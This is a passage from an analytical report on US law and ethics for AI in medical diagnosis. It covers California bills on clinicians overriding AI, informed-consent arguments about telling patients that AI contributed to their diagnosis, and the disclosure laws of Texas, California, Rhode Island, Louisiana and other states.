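The hospitals' coalition objected that AB 2575 would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override software without review or supervision, which could harm patients. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* adds that a hospital could not have taken action against a worker even when a patient was harmed. This would be a serious flaw if the ban on retaliation protected careless overrides, but the digest ties the policy to judgement within a worker's scope of practice and as appropriate for the patient. That gives a hospital some basis to argue that a reckless override wasn't protected.

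Newsom's reasons were narrower, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). He considered the bill's "solely based on" standard of evidence impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Both are real difficulties. Employers rarely act for a single reason, so if a nurse had overridden an alert and had also been late twice, it would be hard to show that she was dismissed for the override alone. The commissioner might also have needed a nursing expert's advice to decide whether the override was a proper use of judgement. The veto also ended the limit on blaming workers in court, though neither reason, as the law firm reports them, concerned that limit. Newsom praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to them.

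AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers AI that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) reports that clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when such software informs a patient's care. Clinics also can't use AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people. Medical boards can act against physicians who break these rules, and licensing boards can seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies thought the bill's definition of AI was too broad and could cover tools already regulated and widely used.

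Legislators softened the main duty before passing it. An earlier version required that no clinical decision be based solely on the software's output and that a professional exercise independent judgement. The final law protects the professional's ability to exercise that judgement, so it isn't clear that a clinic would be in breach if a doctor who has that ability approved every output without thinking. According to Holland & Knight's summary, clinics must ensure that a provider exercises independent judgement, which is a stronger duty than the one in the legislature's digest.

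| | AB 1979 (law from January 2027) | AB 2575 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to override | Clinics must take reasonable steps to preserve independent judgement | State policy that care workers be free to use their judgement |
| Time and information | Possibly part of "reasonable steps" | Notice to staff in the April version, apparently dropped later |
| Protection from punishment | No specific ban on retaliation | Ban on retaliation, with complaints to the Labor Commissioner |
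| Blaming the worker in court | No change | No superseding-cause defence for vendors or clinics |

A hospital that orders nurses to follow every sepsis alert would probably break AB 1979, because the order leaves them no room for judgement. A radiologist paid by the scan has a weaker case, since she is free to disagree with the AI but loses money when she does. A licensing board or court would have to decide whether "reasonable steps" include paying for the time that independent judgement takes. It is also unclear whether autonomous retinopathy software performs a function that California law reserves for licensed people.

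Newsom also signed SB 503, which deals mainly with bias but could help reviewers get the information they need. From 1 January 2027, developers must give clinics documentation on their software's intended uses, foreseeable risks, training data and performance, according to Holland & Knight. In California, this partly replaces the federal model card requirement, which ends four days earlier. The documents go to the clinic, so a nurse facing an alert will benefit only if someone there reads them and puts the relevant facts where she can see them.

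## Notification, consent and explanation

Vendors, clinics and reviewers could meet all of these duties without the patient learning that AI contributed to the diagnosis. People who think the patient should know often call for "transparency" or "consent", but each word covers several obligations a clinic might have to the patient.

### Notice, permission, explanation and refusal

For the 61-year-old woman with chest pain, whose X-ray an AI tool has analysed, a hospital could do any of the following:

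- give her notice that it uses AI, or that it used AI on her X-ray;
- ask her permission before using it;
- explain what part the AI played in her diagnosis, such as what it flagged and whether the radiologist agreed;
- let her refuse the AI, or get a second opinion from a doctor who hasn't seen its output.

A poster in the waiting room notifies a patient that the hospital uses AI, but it doesn't tell her whether AI affected her diagnosis or give her any say in the matter. If she signs a general form that covers "diagnostic technologies", she gives permission without learning that AI is one of them. She may not have a real choice either. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) describes "front-door consent", in which patients either accept the clinic's terms or go without its care.

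Explaining AI's role in a diagnosis necessarily reveals that the hospital used AI, but a doctor can wait until after treatment to explain it, when the patient can no longer refuse. A hospital can also offer every patient a second opinion without mentioning AI.

A patient's consent to the use of AI is separate from her consent to treatment and to the processing of her medical data. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* points out that people use the phrase "consent for medical AI" for all three. For example, a patient who agrees to take a drug has not agreed to let a chatbot company keep her record.

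Some of these measures are much harder to carry out than others. Notifying patients takes a sentence. Asking permission means waiting for an answer before the software runs, which would defeat the purpose of a triage tool that works in seconds. Honouring a refusal may require extra staff. An argument that justifies notice may therefore not justify asking permission or honouring refusals.

### The argument from Canterbury v. Spence

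In 1959 the surgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk with back pain. Canterbury said Spence never told him the operation could cause paralysis, a risk Spence later put at about 1%. The day after the operation Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Spence testified that telling patients about the risk wasn't good practice, because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

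The trial judge ruled against Canterbury without letting the jury decide, and he appealed. The D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) ordered a new trial and became the classic statement of the view that the patient's needs, rather than doctors' customs, determine what a doctor must disclose. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Adults of sound mind have the right to decide what happens to their own bodies.
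2. They can use that right only if they know the facts that matter to the decision, and most patients depend on their doctor for those facts.
3. A fact is "material" if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it when deciding whether to accept the treatment.
4. A reasonable person would attach significance to AI's part in the diagnosis.
5. No exception, such as an emergency, applies.

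If all five premises are true, the doctor has to tell the patient. Most of the dispute is about premise 4, but premise 3 already goes beyond the ruling. The D.C. Circuit considered the risks of a treatment, the alternatives to it and what would happen without it, but not how the doctor had arrived at the diagnosis. To extend the ruling to AI, one has to argue that the value of a treatment depends on whether the diagnosis is right. That argument is reasonable, because the woman deciding whether to take a blood thinner, which can cause serious bleeding, needs to know how likely it is that she has a clot.

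If a patient needs to know how reliable her diagnosis is, she learns little from being told only that AI was involved. An AI flag for a clot hardly affects her decision when a radiologist has seen the same clot on the scan. But if the doctor suspects a clot only because a language model suggested it, the patient should know that nobody has confirmed it, just as she should if the suggestion had come from a colleague on the phone. On this view, AI's part is material only when it changes how likely the diagnosis is to be right or gives the patient another option, such as a further test.

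US law also limits the argument. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, explains that states are split roughly evenly between a patient-based standard like the D.C. Circuit's and a physician-based standard, which requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would. Doctors have no settled custom for a new technology, and Cohen's impression is that few mention the older computer aids they use. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, which leaves out most diagnosis.

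Even under the patient-based standard, a patient who sues must prove that the doctor failed to disclose a specific risk, that this risk caused the harm, and that a prudent person told of it would have refused. Suppose the AI wrongly reports a clot, and the doctor agrees and prescribes a blood thinner that causes a bleed. If the AI had a good record, it would be hard for the patient to show that a prudent person would have refused the doctor's recommendation if told that AI had contributed to it.

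### Substituted surgeons and outsourced readings

Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, defends premise 4 on grounds that don't depend on reliability. The note argues that patients have a right to know who or what exercised authority over their care, so a judgement by something other than a human is material in itself. It proposes that doctors acknowledge AI once it goes from a background tool to a meaningful participant in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Doctors would have to notify patients, but wouldn't have to explain the technology, let patients veto it or offer care without it.

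Rodriguez draws on cases in which courts have treated the identity of the decision-maker as important to the patient, such as when a hospital substitutes one surgeon for another, lets a trainee take part or outsources the reading of a scan. The clearest cases involve surgery. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), which Cohen describes, a man who said he had asked for a particular urologist learned only afterwards that two colleagues from the same practice had removed his kidney stones. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a patient has the right to know who will operate. A Pennsylvania court later wrote that a patient can recover nominal damages for an unauthorised operation even if it did no harm. These rulings support Rodriguez because they protect the patient's choice of surgeon as well as the patient's safety.

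The analogy with surgery is difficult because surgeons touch the patient's body and diagnosticians mostly don't. Cohen notes that informed consent cases rarely concern diagnosis. To test the analogy, he imagines a patient who goes to a famous diagnostician and gets a diagnosis that a junior colleague made in secret. He thinks the patient might have a claim, and that the comparison with AI becomes stronger the more automatically the doctor adopts the output. Rodriguez opens with a similar example, in which a doctor announces that a scan shows no tumour and the patient later learns that an algorithm had ruled out cancer. The analogy is much weaker for a radiologist who reads the whole scan and also sees the software's marks.

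The outsourced reading is a closer match because it is a diagnosis. If a hospital sends a night-time scan to a radiologist in another city, someone the patient has never heard of makes the diagnosis. AI resembles that radiologist when it takes over part of a person's job. In the Swedish breast screening trial, for instance, software selected which scans would have one reader instead of two. When AI only adds to a full human reading, it doesn't replace anyone, so the analogy gives the patient little reason to expect to be told.

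Rodriguez's threshold will also be hard to apply case by case, because doctors often can't tell how much an AI output influenced them. A clinic would do better to decide whether each tool is a meaningful participant in diagnosis and, if so, tell every patient whose diagnosis involves it.

Cohen tentatively concludes that doctors generally don't break existing consent law by staying silent about AI. He compares an AI recommendation to other influences on a doctor's thinking, such as half-remembered lectures, journal articles and the last 30 patients. No court expects a doctor to list these. A patient would want to know if the doctor had consulted an astrologer, but that is because nobody has good reason to trust astrology. Doctors can rely on AI they can't explain if they have good evidence that it is accurate, just as they relied on aspirin before anyone knew how it worked.

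He thinks a claim is more plausible when:

- the doctor falsely denies using AI after the patient asks;
- the doctor has no good evidence that the AI is reliable, or can't see how it reached its answer;
- the AI plays an outsized part in the decision;
- the clinic uses it to cut costs rather than improve care;
- the decision concerns surgery.

The clinic itself might also have a duty to obtain informed consent. In a 2012 Utah case that Cohen regards as an outlier, a hospital let staff use a portable ventilator left there for a sales demonstration. The machine failed and a child died. The court held that a hospital should obtain informed consent when it authorises unfamiliar equipment. That holding could apply to an AI tool that a clinic hasn't tested on its own patients.

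Five years after Cohen's article, the law had changed little. According to Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, there is little case law, and consent doctrine doesn't necessarily require disclosure in most cases (Medical Economics, 2025). She makes exceptions when a patient asks directly or when the AI output is material to a surgical or treatment decision. She thinks the ethical case for disclosure is stronger and favours "proportionate transparency". Some legislatures have since required disclosure by statute.

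### Hatherley's case against a duty to disclose

In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley denies that clinicians have a general ethical duty to tell patients when they use it. He rejects four arguments for such a duty, which appeal to risk, materiality, autonomy and patients' rights. He considers software that supports a clinician's decision and doesn't keep learning after approval. He leaves open whether telling patients would be better, even if it isn't obligatory.

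Supporters of the risk argument say that AI can fail in new settings, work less well for some groups or be compromised by a cyberattack. Hatherley replies that the danger from attacks is exaggerated and that a hospital shouldn't use an unreliable system in the first place. Asking the patient to accept the risk moves responsibility away from the people who could have reduced it. Spector-Bagdady and London agree that consent can't justify using a tool that lacks adequate evidence, since patients can't assess or correct its defects.

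Disclosure should not replace testing, but even a well-tested tool is wrong for some patients, and a patient who knows what the tool relied on can sometimes catch the error. For example, if a doctor tells a patient that the software gave weight to her recent operation, she can reply that the operation was three years ago.

Hatherley also sees a double standard in asking doctors to disclose an algorithm's biases but not their own. In practice, though, doctors rarely have figures for their own bias, whereas a clinic that has tested an algorithm may know how many more cases it misses in older patients than in younger ones. An older patient could use that figure when deciding whether to have another test.

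Findley and colleagues hold that a fact is material if learning it would lead many patients to change their decision. Hatherley responds by repeating Cohen's comparison with lectures and journals, and adds that patients' preferences can't settle what doctors ought to disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them. He also argues that distrusting algorithms even when they perform better is irrational, so a reasonable patient wouldn't do it.

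The example of the gay doctor shows that a survey alone can't establish a duty. The argument about irrational distrust goes too far, because distrust is irrational only when the patient has good reason to think the AI performs better for people like them. An AI output also isn't quite like a journal article, because an article reports on other patients, while the output is about the patient being diagnosed and so is closer to a colleague's opinion.

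The autonomy argument is that AI can bring someone else's values into the decision. Hatherley's examples include IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favoured treatments that prolong life over those that preserve its quality. He replies that textbooks contain values too, and that patients keep their autonomy if the doctor knows which values the software contains and discusses the options with them. If the doctor can't explain an opaque recommendation, telling the patient that it came from AI doesn't give them the reasons for it.

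That answer depends on the doctor knowing how the software ranks treatments, which many won't. Notice is also the wrong remedy here, because telling a cancer patient "we used AI" doesn't reveal the trade-off. In this case the doctor owes the patient an explanation, such as "this program puts survival first, and another drug would probably leave you feeling better", so that the patient can make a choice.

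More broadly, Hatherley worries that clinics will treat disclosure as proof that they have done their duty. They might, but they might also treat a signature on a report that way, and this misuse would not make either one worthless.

### Refusing AI and asking for a second opinion

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse AI involvement in their diagnosis and treatment planning. Hatherley explains that this right has a weak version, which covers diagnosis performed entirely by AI, and a strong version, which covers any involvement. The strong version would require disclosure, since patients can't refuse what they don't know about. Ploug and Holm base the right to refuse on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the fear that a few companies will come to control diagnosis.

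Hatherley objects that such a right would be far too broad. Patients have had rational concerns about managed care (insurance arrangements that control costs by limiting treatment), but those concerns didn't give them a right to be treated outside it. And once AI is built into X-ray machines and ECG recorders, a hospital would have to run a second set of equipment for patients who refuse AI. Ploug and Holm reply that patients could then demand less AI rather than none, which Hatherley thinks concedes much of their argument.

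His objection works against the strong right but leaves most of the weak one intact. A patient can have good reasons to want a person involved that don't depend on any view about where society is heading. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) starts from those reasons. A patient may not want an outside company to receive their record, or may belong to a group on whom nobody has tested the model. The paper distinguishes a claim to be left alone, such as "don't put my details into a chatbot", from a claim on the hospital's resources, such as "have someone do this without AI". The first claim is stronger because the hospital can usually meet it by doing less.

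They suggest that a doctor whose patient objects to a language model should:

1. find out what the patient means by AI and what worries them;
2. say where the model contributes to care, and whether identifiable data leave the institution;
3. work out which uses the clinic can avoid safely and without disproportionate effort;
4. explain the alternatives and their drawbacks, such as a slower review;
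5. record the patient's reasons, what they agreed and any limits.

The doctor then respects the patient's preference where feasible. A patient worried mainly about privacy may accept a model that runs inside the hospital, so the opening conversation can make a refusal unnecessary.

Ploug and other colleagues have also proposed a right to a second opinion, which is easier to grant than a right to refuse. The clinic can keep using AI for everyone, and only patients who ask add to the workload. In the earlier example of a screening programme with 10,000 women, AI saved 9,000 readings. If 200 women asked for another radiologist to read their scans, it would still save 8,800. The second radiologist must not see the AI's output, or they may repeat its error. If the readings differ, someone has to explain the difference to the patient.

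A second opinion does not help a patient who objects to sharing data, because the software has already processed the scan. It also comes too late for a decision needed within minutes.

### Asking, telling or doing neither

The arguments support different duties for different tools, so a clinic needs a way to decide which duty applies. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) introduces a framework that Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, published in *JAMA* with her colleagues Char and Xu. The framework covers tools that a person oversees, because autonomous use is rare. They observe that doctors seldom discuss automatic ECG readers or rule-based risk scores with patients, although these affect treatment. They ask whether doctors should treat AI the same way, given survey evidence that many patients would think differently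 about care guided by AI.

A clinic can ask for the patient's consent, notify the patient or do neither. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from the nurses' malpractice insurance provider NSO, lists these options and considers the risk of physical harm first. It recommends a policy for each tool, which saves doctors from deciding separately for every patient.

Risk can't settle the whole question, because asking permission is pointless if the patient has no practical way to say no. Taking both considerations together gives different answers for three tools:

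| Tool | Risk of physical harm | Can the patient usefully say no? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI search that finds a guideline, which the doctor then reads | Low, since the doctor relies on the guideline | Hardly | Neither |
| Sepsis alert in the hospital's record system | High if staff miss a case or treat a false alarm | No, it runs for every patient | Tell |
| Chatbot that interviews the patient before a doctor reviews the case | Depends on the symptoms, and can be high | Yes, by talking to a clinician | Ask |

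Sepsis alerts show why high risk doesn't always call for consent. Spector-Bagdady and London point out that usually neither the patient nor the clinician can opt out of them. Evidence that they help patients as a whole justifies the alerts, and a line in the admission leaflet can serve as notice. The same article treats using a mental health chatbot before a therapy appointment as a matter of personal preference. Some people would rather type than talk, and others would hate it, so the clinic should ask. It should still have evidence that the chatbot works before offering it.

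Professionals disagree about how widely the middle option should apply. In the focus groups described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates and ethicists tended to favour notifying patients at the point of care, especially about diagnoses and treatment plans. Physicians feared that this would overwhelm patients and add to paperwork. One bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for the type of suture they use. This is a fair objection to seeking permission for every tool, since letting patients veto sutures could lead to worse surgery. It is less persuasive as an objection to notification, which leaves the choice of suture or software with the surgeon.

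### Four hard cases

**The AI is more accurate than the doctor.** In this case, the better course is to tell the patient how accurate the AI is. In the lung pathology trial, the AI was wrong far less often than the pathologists were on their own, so a patient who heard about the AI and refused it could end up with a worse diagnosis. That risk doesn't justify saying nothing, because the D.C. Circuit has held that doctors can't stay silent just because the truth might lead a patient to forgo treatment they need.

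High accuracy also raises the question of whether a doctor should mention a good AI tool that they aren't using. The D.C. Circuit wrote that due care may require a doctor to mention an alternative treatment that promises greater benefit. Applying that to a method of diagnosis would be new, but a patient facing lung surgery could reasonably care more about a good tool the doctor didn't use than about the AI the doctor did use.

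**The doctor overrode the AI.** A sensible rule is to tell the patient about an override when the condition is serious, some doubt remains after the doctor has checked, and the patient could do something about it. Most pneumothorax flags in the earlier example were false alarms, and mentioning one would frighten the patient about a collapsed lung that the radiologist had just ruled out. But if the software rates a lung nodule as suspicious, the radiologist thinks it is an old scar, and another scan in three months would show whether it is, the patient has a real choice between waiting and investigating. Not telling the patient also carries a risk for the doctor, since NSO expects the use of AI to come to light in litigation.

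**The patient refuses AI and the clinic has no other reading to offer.** Suppose a woman with diabetes refuses autonomous retinal screening at her doctor's practice, and the nearest eye specialist has a three-month wait. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends respecting a refusal when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, without unjustified delay or inferior care. Seeing the specialist is a reasonable alternative but a slow one, so the practice should refer her, tell her how the delay could affect her sight, and continue the rest of her diabetes care as before. It doesn't have to hire an eye specialist. If her vision had suddenly worsened, she would need an urgent specialist appointment regardless of any AI result, and the practice should arrange it.

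**Doctors can act without consent in some emergencies.** The D.C. Circuit recognised an exception for patients who can't consent and face imminent harm that outweighs the danger of the treatment, though the doctor should try to reach a relative if time allows. A doctor treating an unconscious man for a suspected stroke can therefore act on an AI alert without permission. The exception doesn't cover every busy emergency department, because a conscious patient can usually take in one sentence about the software. The doctor should still tell the man afterwards that AI took part and what it contributed. It is too late for him to consent or refuse, but he may need the information if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

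### Whether careful review makes telling unnecessary

Some people think that doctors who properly review an AI's output don't need to tell patients it was used. *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* reports interviews in Northern Ireland in which some participants suggested that patients may not need to be informed after the initial testing. Responsibility would rest with the clinician, who had judged the software fit for purpose. On this view, patients still get the doctor's judgement they came for. Cohen's analysis partly supports this, since AI looks less like a substitute for the doctor when it is one input among many.

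The opposing answer is that review doesn't undo everything the AI has done. Before a radiologist opens the scan, triage software has already changed the order of the queue, and screening software may have assigned the scan to only one radiologist. Reviewers also miss many of the AI's errors. A patient who knows about the AI can supply a fact that neither the AI nor the doctor had. Rodriguez holds that even perfect review might not be enough if the AI meaningfully shaped the judgement, because the patient's right to know doesn't depend on whether the answer was correct.

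Careful review is a good reason not to ask patients' permission for most AI tools, since they still get a doctor's own judgement, but it is a weaker reason not to tell them. Notice is easy to give, and patients can't check for themselves how thorough the review was. In the earlier audit example, reviewers had approved most of the rash tool's errors, and each of those patients would have had a doctor's name on the diagnosis. A clinic that gives human review as its reason for not telling patients should at least have measured how many of the AI's errors its reviewers catch.

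## Laws that require patients to be told

Some U.S. states require that patients be told about AI use, but they differ on whether human review makes the notice unnecessary. Texas requires doctors who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients that they use it. California lets a clinic omit the notice if a licensed person has read the AI-generated message first. Rhode Island's and Louisiana's notification laws cover only software that documents or transcribes a visit. No federal statute requires doctors to disclose that AI contributed to a diagnosis, so a patient's right to know depends on the state and the kind of tool.

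| Law | Trigger | Who must tell | When and how | Exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188 (September 2025) | AI used for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations | The practitioner | Not specified | None | Up to $5,000 per negligent violation, $25,000 if knowing, $250,000 for misusing health data for gain; licence action after three violations |
| Texas HB 149 (January 2026) | AI used in relation to health care | The provider of the care | By the first day of care, in plain language; a web link is enough | In an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible | $10,000 to $12,000 per curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 if uncurable, after 60 days to put it right |
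| California AB 3030 (January 2025) | Generative AI produces a message to a patient about their health | The clinic | In the message itself | A licensed person has read and reviewed the message | Action by licensing authorities |
| Rhode Island notification act (June 2026) | AI documents a visit | The provider or facility | Not specified | None | Apparently none |
| Louisiana Act 649 (August 2026) | A clinician records a visit for AI to transcribe | The clinician | Aloud, before recording | None | Discipline by the licensing board |

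### Review and disclosure under Texas SB 1188

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, which deals mainly with electronic health records, added section 183.005 to the state's Health and Safety Code. Under that section, a practitioner who uses AI "for diagnostic purposes" "must disclose the practitioner's use of that technology to the practitioner's ...". The section allows this use only if the practitioner acts within the scope of their licence, no other law prohibits the use, and the practitioner reviews "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

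Diagnostic purposes include recommendations on "a diagnosis or course of treatment based on a patient's medical record". The section applies whether or not the tool is a medical device or the clinic bought it, so it covers an emergency doctor who privately gives a patient's history to a chatbot. It also applies whether or not the AI changed the doctor's mind, because a doctor who read the answer and rejected it has still used AI.

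This trigger is easy to apply when a doctor chooses to consult a tool, but harder when the tool runs by itself. If a hospital installs triage software that reorders a radiologist's queue, the radiologist may not know which scans were moved, and the section doesn't specify whether the radiologist has "used" the software.

The duty to review applies only to records, such as a drafted note or report, so it may not cover an alert that leaves no entry in the chart. A doctor could also meet the duty by comparing a drafted report with the scan, correcting the mistakes and signing it, without having formed a diagnosis before reading the draft. The section doesn't require proof that the review took place. Texas has set stricter terms for behaviour analysts, who must personally verify treatment materials that AI helped to produce and document the check in the client's file, according to Manatt Health's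 *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026).

Texas's SB 1188 doesn't specify how doctors should tell patients about AI use, as Pierce (2025) notes in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, written for the Texas Medical Association. A doctor could mention the AI during the visit, add a sentence to the report or rely on a registration form. The section also has no deadline, so read literally, it lets a doctor wait until after treatment to tell the patient.

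The attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, and the state must investigate any credible allegation. A licensing agency can suspend or revoke a licence only after three or more violations. The penalty for negligence is capped at $5,000 for each violation in a year, "regardless of how long the violation continues". If a clinic told none of its 2,000 patients, a court might count this as one continuing violation, with a maximum penalty of $5,000, or as 2,000 separate violations, with a maximum of $10 million.

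### Two readings of Texas HB 149

HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, is a general law on AI. Under its notice rule, section 552.051(b) of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a government agency whose AI system is meant to interact with consumers must tell each of them that they are interacting with AI.

Subsection (f) extends the rule to health care, including private care. If an AI system "is used in relation to health care service or treatment", the provider must give the disclosure under Subsection (b) to the patient or the patient's representative by the date the service or treatment is first provided. In an emergency, the provider must do so "as soon as reasonably possible".

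Advisers disagree about which uses this covers. Pierce applies it to care in which the patient interacts with an AI system. The law firm AGG, in *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients*, applies it to any provider that uses AI in relation to a health care service. Each reading has some support in the text. The broader one fits the trigger, which is use in relation to care, and the deadline, which runs from the first day of care and would be odd if legislators had only chatbots in mind. The narrower one fits the required statement that the patient is interacting with AI, which would be untrue for a patient whose scan a program analysed in another room.

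SB 1188 already requires disclosure when AI is used for diagnosis, so there the disagreement affects only the deadline and the penalty. It matters more for an AI scribe that writes notes and has no diagnostic purpose. A Texas clinic has to tell patients about the scribe under AGG's reading, but probably doesn't under Pierce's.

Both readings cover software that communicates with patients. Manatt Health reports one such product from UpDoc, which announced FDA clearance in late June 2026. The product uses a large language model to communicate with patients between appointments and adjusts their medicine doses within limits set by a clinician.

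The notice must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, even if the use of AI is obvious. It may not use a "dark pattern", a design that manipulates people's choices. A link to a web page is enough. An earlier version of the Texas bill would have let health care providers make the disclosure through "entry waiver forms". The final law dropped that provision. It doesn't forbid such forms, but a single line deep in a long form would hardly be conspicuous.

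Patients can't sue under HB 149, but they can complain on the attorney general's website. The attorney general must give a provider 60 days to correct a violation before going to court. It isn't clear how a provider would correct a missed notice. It could change its forms and tell the patient late, but it couldn't tell her on the first day of care. If a court found the violation uncurable for this reason, the penalty would be at least $80,000, more than three times the maximum for knowingly failing to disclose under SB 1188. A court might reject that result because it would make the 60-day period useless for most missed notices. The law also presumes that the provider used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise.

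### AI that documents or records a visit

Rhode Island's Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act requires providers and facilities that use AI to document in-person or telehealth visits to notify patients and "review the AI-generated documentation for accuracy after the visit". The law blog Data Protection Report reproduces this requirement, which is the act's only operative sentence. The act defines AI as "any technology that can simulate human intelligence" and lists machine learning and natural language processing among its examples. This definition could include older software with hand-written rules.

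The broad definition has little effect because the notice requirement is so narrow. Data Protection Report notes that the act doesn't require notice of other uses, such as reading X-rays. A patient in Providence therefore has a right to know about the scribe, even if it had little influence on her diagnosis, but this act gives her no right to know that software found the nodule in her lung. There is a reasonable case for starting with scribes, because they capture everything the patient says, often for an outside company to process, and a patient who objects can ask the doctor to take notes by hand.

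The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act* (2026) changed on its way through the legislature. As introduced in February, it required notice but no review. The Assembly's announcement, *Law sponsored by Sen. Lauria, Rep. Tanzi requires disclosure of AI use* (2026), came out after the governor had signed the act. In it, Senator Pamela Lauria, a nurse practitioner and one of the sponsors, said patients would also "have the option to opt-out", but the act's operative sentence contains no such option. A patient who objects therefore depends on the clinic's willingness to switch the scribe off.

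Data Protection Report gives the act's start date as 16 June 2026, while Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) gives 22 June. The bill as introduced set no penalty, and neither account mentions one in the final act.

Louisiana's Act 649 has an even narrower trigger. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026), a licensed professional must "verbally disclose the use of any recording device, software, or service" before recording any part of an appointment or treatment for AI to transcribe. Read literally, this requires the doctor to mention the recording but not the AI, so "I'm going to record our conversation" would be enough. The official summary, the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026), describes the duty as disclosing the use of a device or software that transcribes with AI, so a careful doctor would mention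 both the recording and the AI.

The act doesn't require the patient's agreement, although the bill's official web page, the Louisiana Legislature's *HB475* (2026), still calls it a consent requirement. A board may discipline a professional who breaks the rule, but the professional is immune from civil liability except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A patient whose doctor forgot to mention the recording would therefore have difficulty suing.

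### California's exemption for reviewed messages

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when a clinic uses generative AI to produce written or spoken messages to patients about their health. It doesn't cover messages about appointments or bills. Each message must include clear instructions for reaching a human and a disclaimer that generative AI produced it. The position of the disclaimer depends on the medium:

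- at the beginning of a letter or email;
- on display throughout an online chat or a video;
- spoken at the start and end of an audio message.

These requirements don't apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added the exemption in June 2024, according to the Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill. Suppose a language model drafts a message telling a patient that her blood test makes a clot unlikely. The message needs a disclaimer and contact instructions if the system sends it automatically, but not if a nurse reads and reviews it first.

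The case for the exemption is that the nurse has taken responsibility for the message, much as a doctor does for a letter that a colleague drafted. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to check messages before sending them. If every routine message carried a disclaimer, patients might stop noticing it on messages that no one had checked.

The weakness of AB 3030's exemption for reviewed messages is that the law doesn't define a review. It sets no minimum time, requires no record and doesn't require that the reviewer be able to judge the result without the AI's draft. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 messages and 30 contain a misleading error. If reviewers catch 60% of these errors, near the top of the range in the experiments on diagnosis, 12 misleading messages reach patients. If they catch 20%, 24 do. None of these messages has to carry the disclaimer that an unreviewed message would,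 so patients have less reason to question them. A clinic can still keep the disclaimer on messages it has reviewed.

In the g-AMIE design, an AI interviews the patient and a physician later approves a message with the diagnosis. If a California clinic adopted this design, the approved message would be exempt from the disclaimer requirement. The interview would probably need a disclaimer throughout, because nobody reads the AI's questions before the patient does.

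AB 3030 doesn't cover most of the AI that contributes to diagnosis. Its definition of generative AI refers to "derived synthetic content", which LexBlog explains as newly created output, as opposed to a prediction or recommendation about existing data. A sepsis score or a flag on an X-ray is a prediction. A list of possible diagnoses that a language model writes for a doctor is newly created, but it isn't a communication with the patient.

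### Consent in therapy and Colorado's retreat

Manatt Health counted more than 280 state bills on AI in health care in 2026, of which governors had signed 33 by about July. Most of the new laws on clinical care concern psychotherapy, where several states require permission as well as notice.

- Maine requires therapists to get consent before AI supports a session that is recorded or transcribed. They must first explain in writing what the tool is for and how the company will store, use and delete the data.
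- Colorado requires written consent before AI records or transcribes a therapy session.
- Rhode Island has a second act, on mental health care, which requires written consent for some uses of AI in recorded or transcribed sessions. Nixon Peabody notes that it exempts tools the FDA has reviewed and cleared.
- Arizona's board for behavioural health will require professionals to obtain and document informed consent before any service that involves AI. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, give its start date as 1 January 2027.

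Arizona's rule is the most likely to affect diagnosis because it isn't limited to recordings. It would cover software that suggests a psychiatric diagnosis from a questionnaire. Requiring consent in therapy is sensible, since patients reveal private matters and a therapist can usually work without the software if a patient refuses.

Colorado also had a broader law that could have affected diagnosis. Its 2024 AI Act would have required businesses in many sectors to tell people when using a high-risk AI system to make an important decision about them. The state replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. Under the new version, businesses can generally meet the notice requirement by posting a prominent notice on a website. According to Manatt Health, the new law also exempts FDA-regulated devices and, for most purposes, organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.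 Those organisations include most hospitals, so the new law offers little to a Colorado patient if software misreads her scan.

### Whether federal law overrides the state rules

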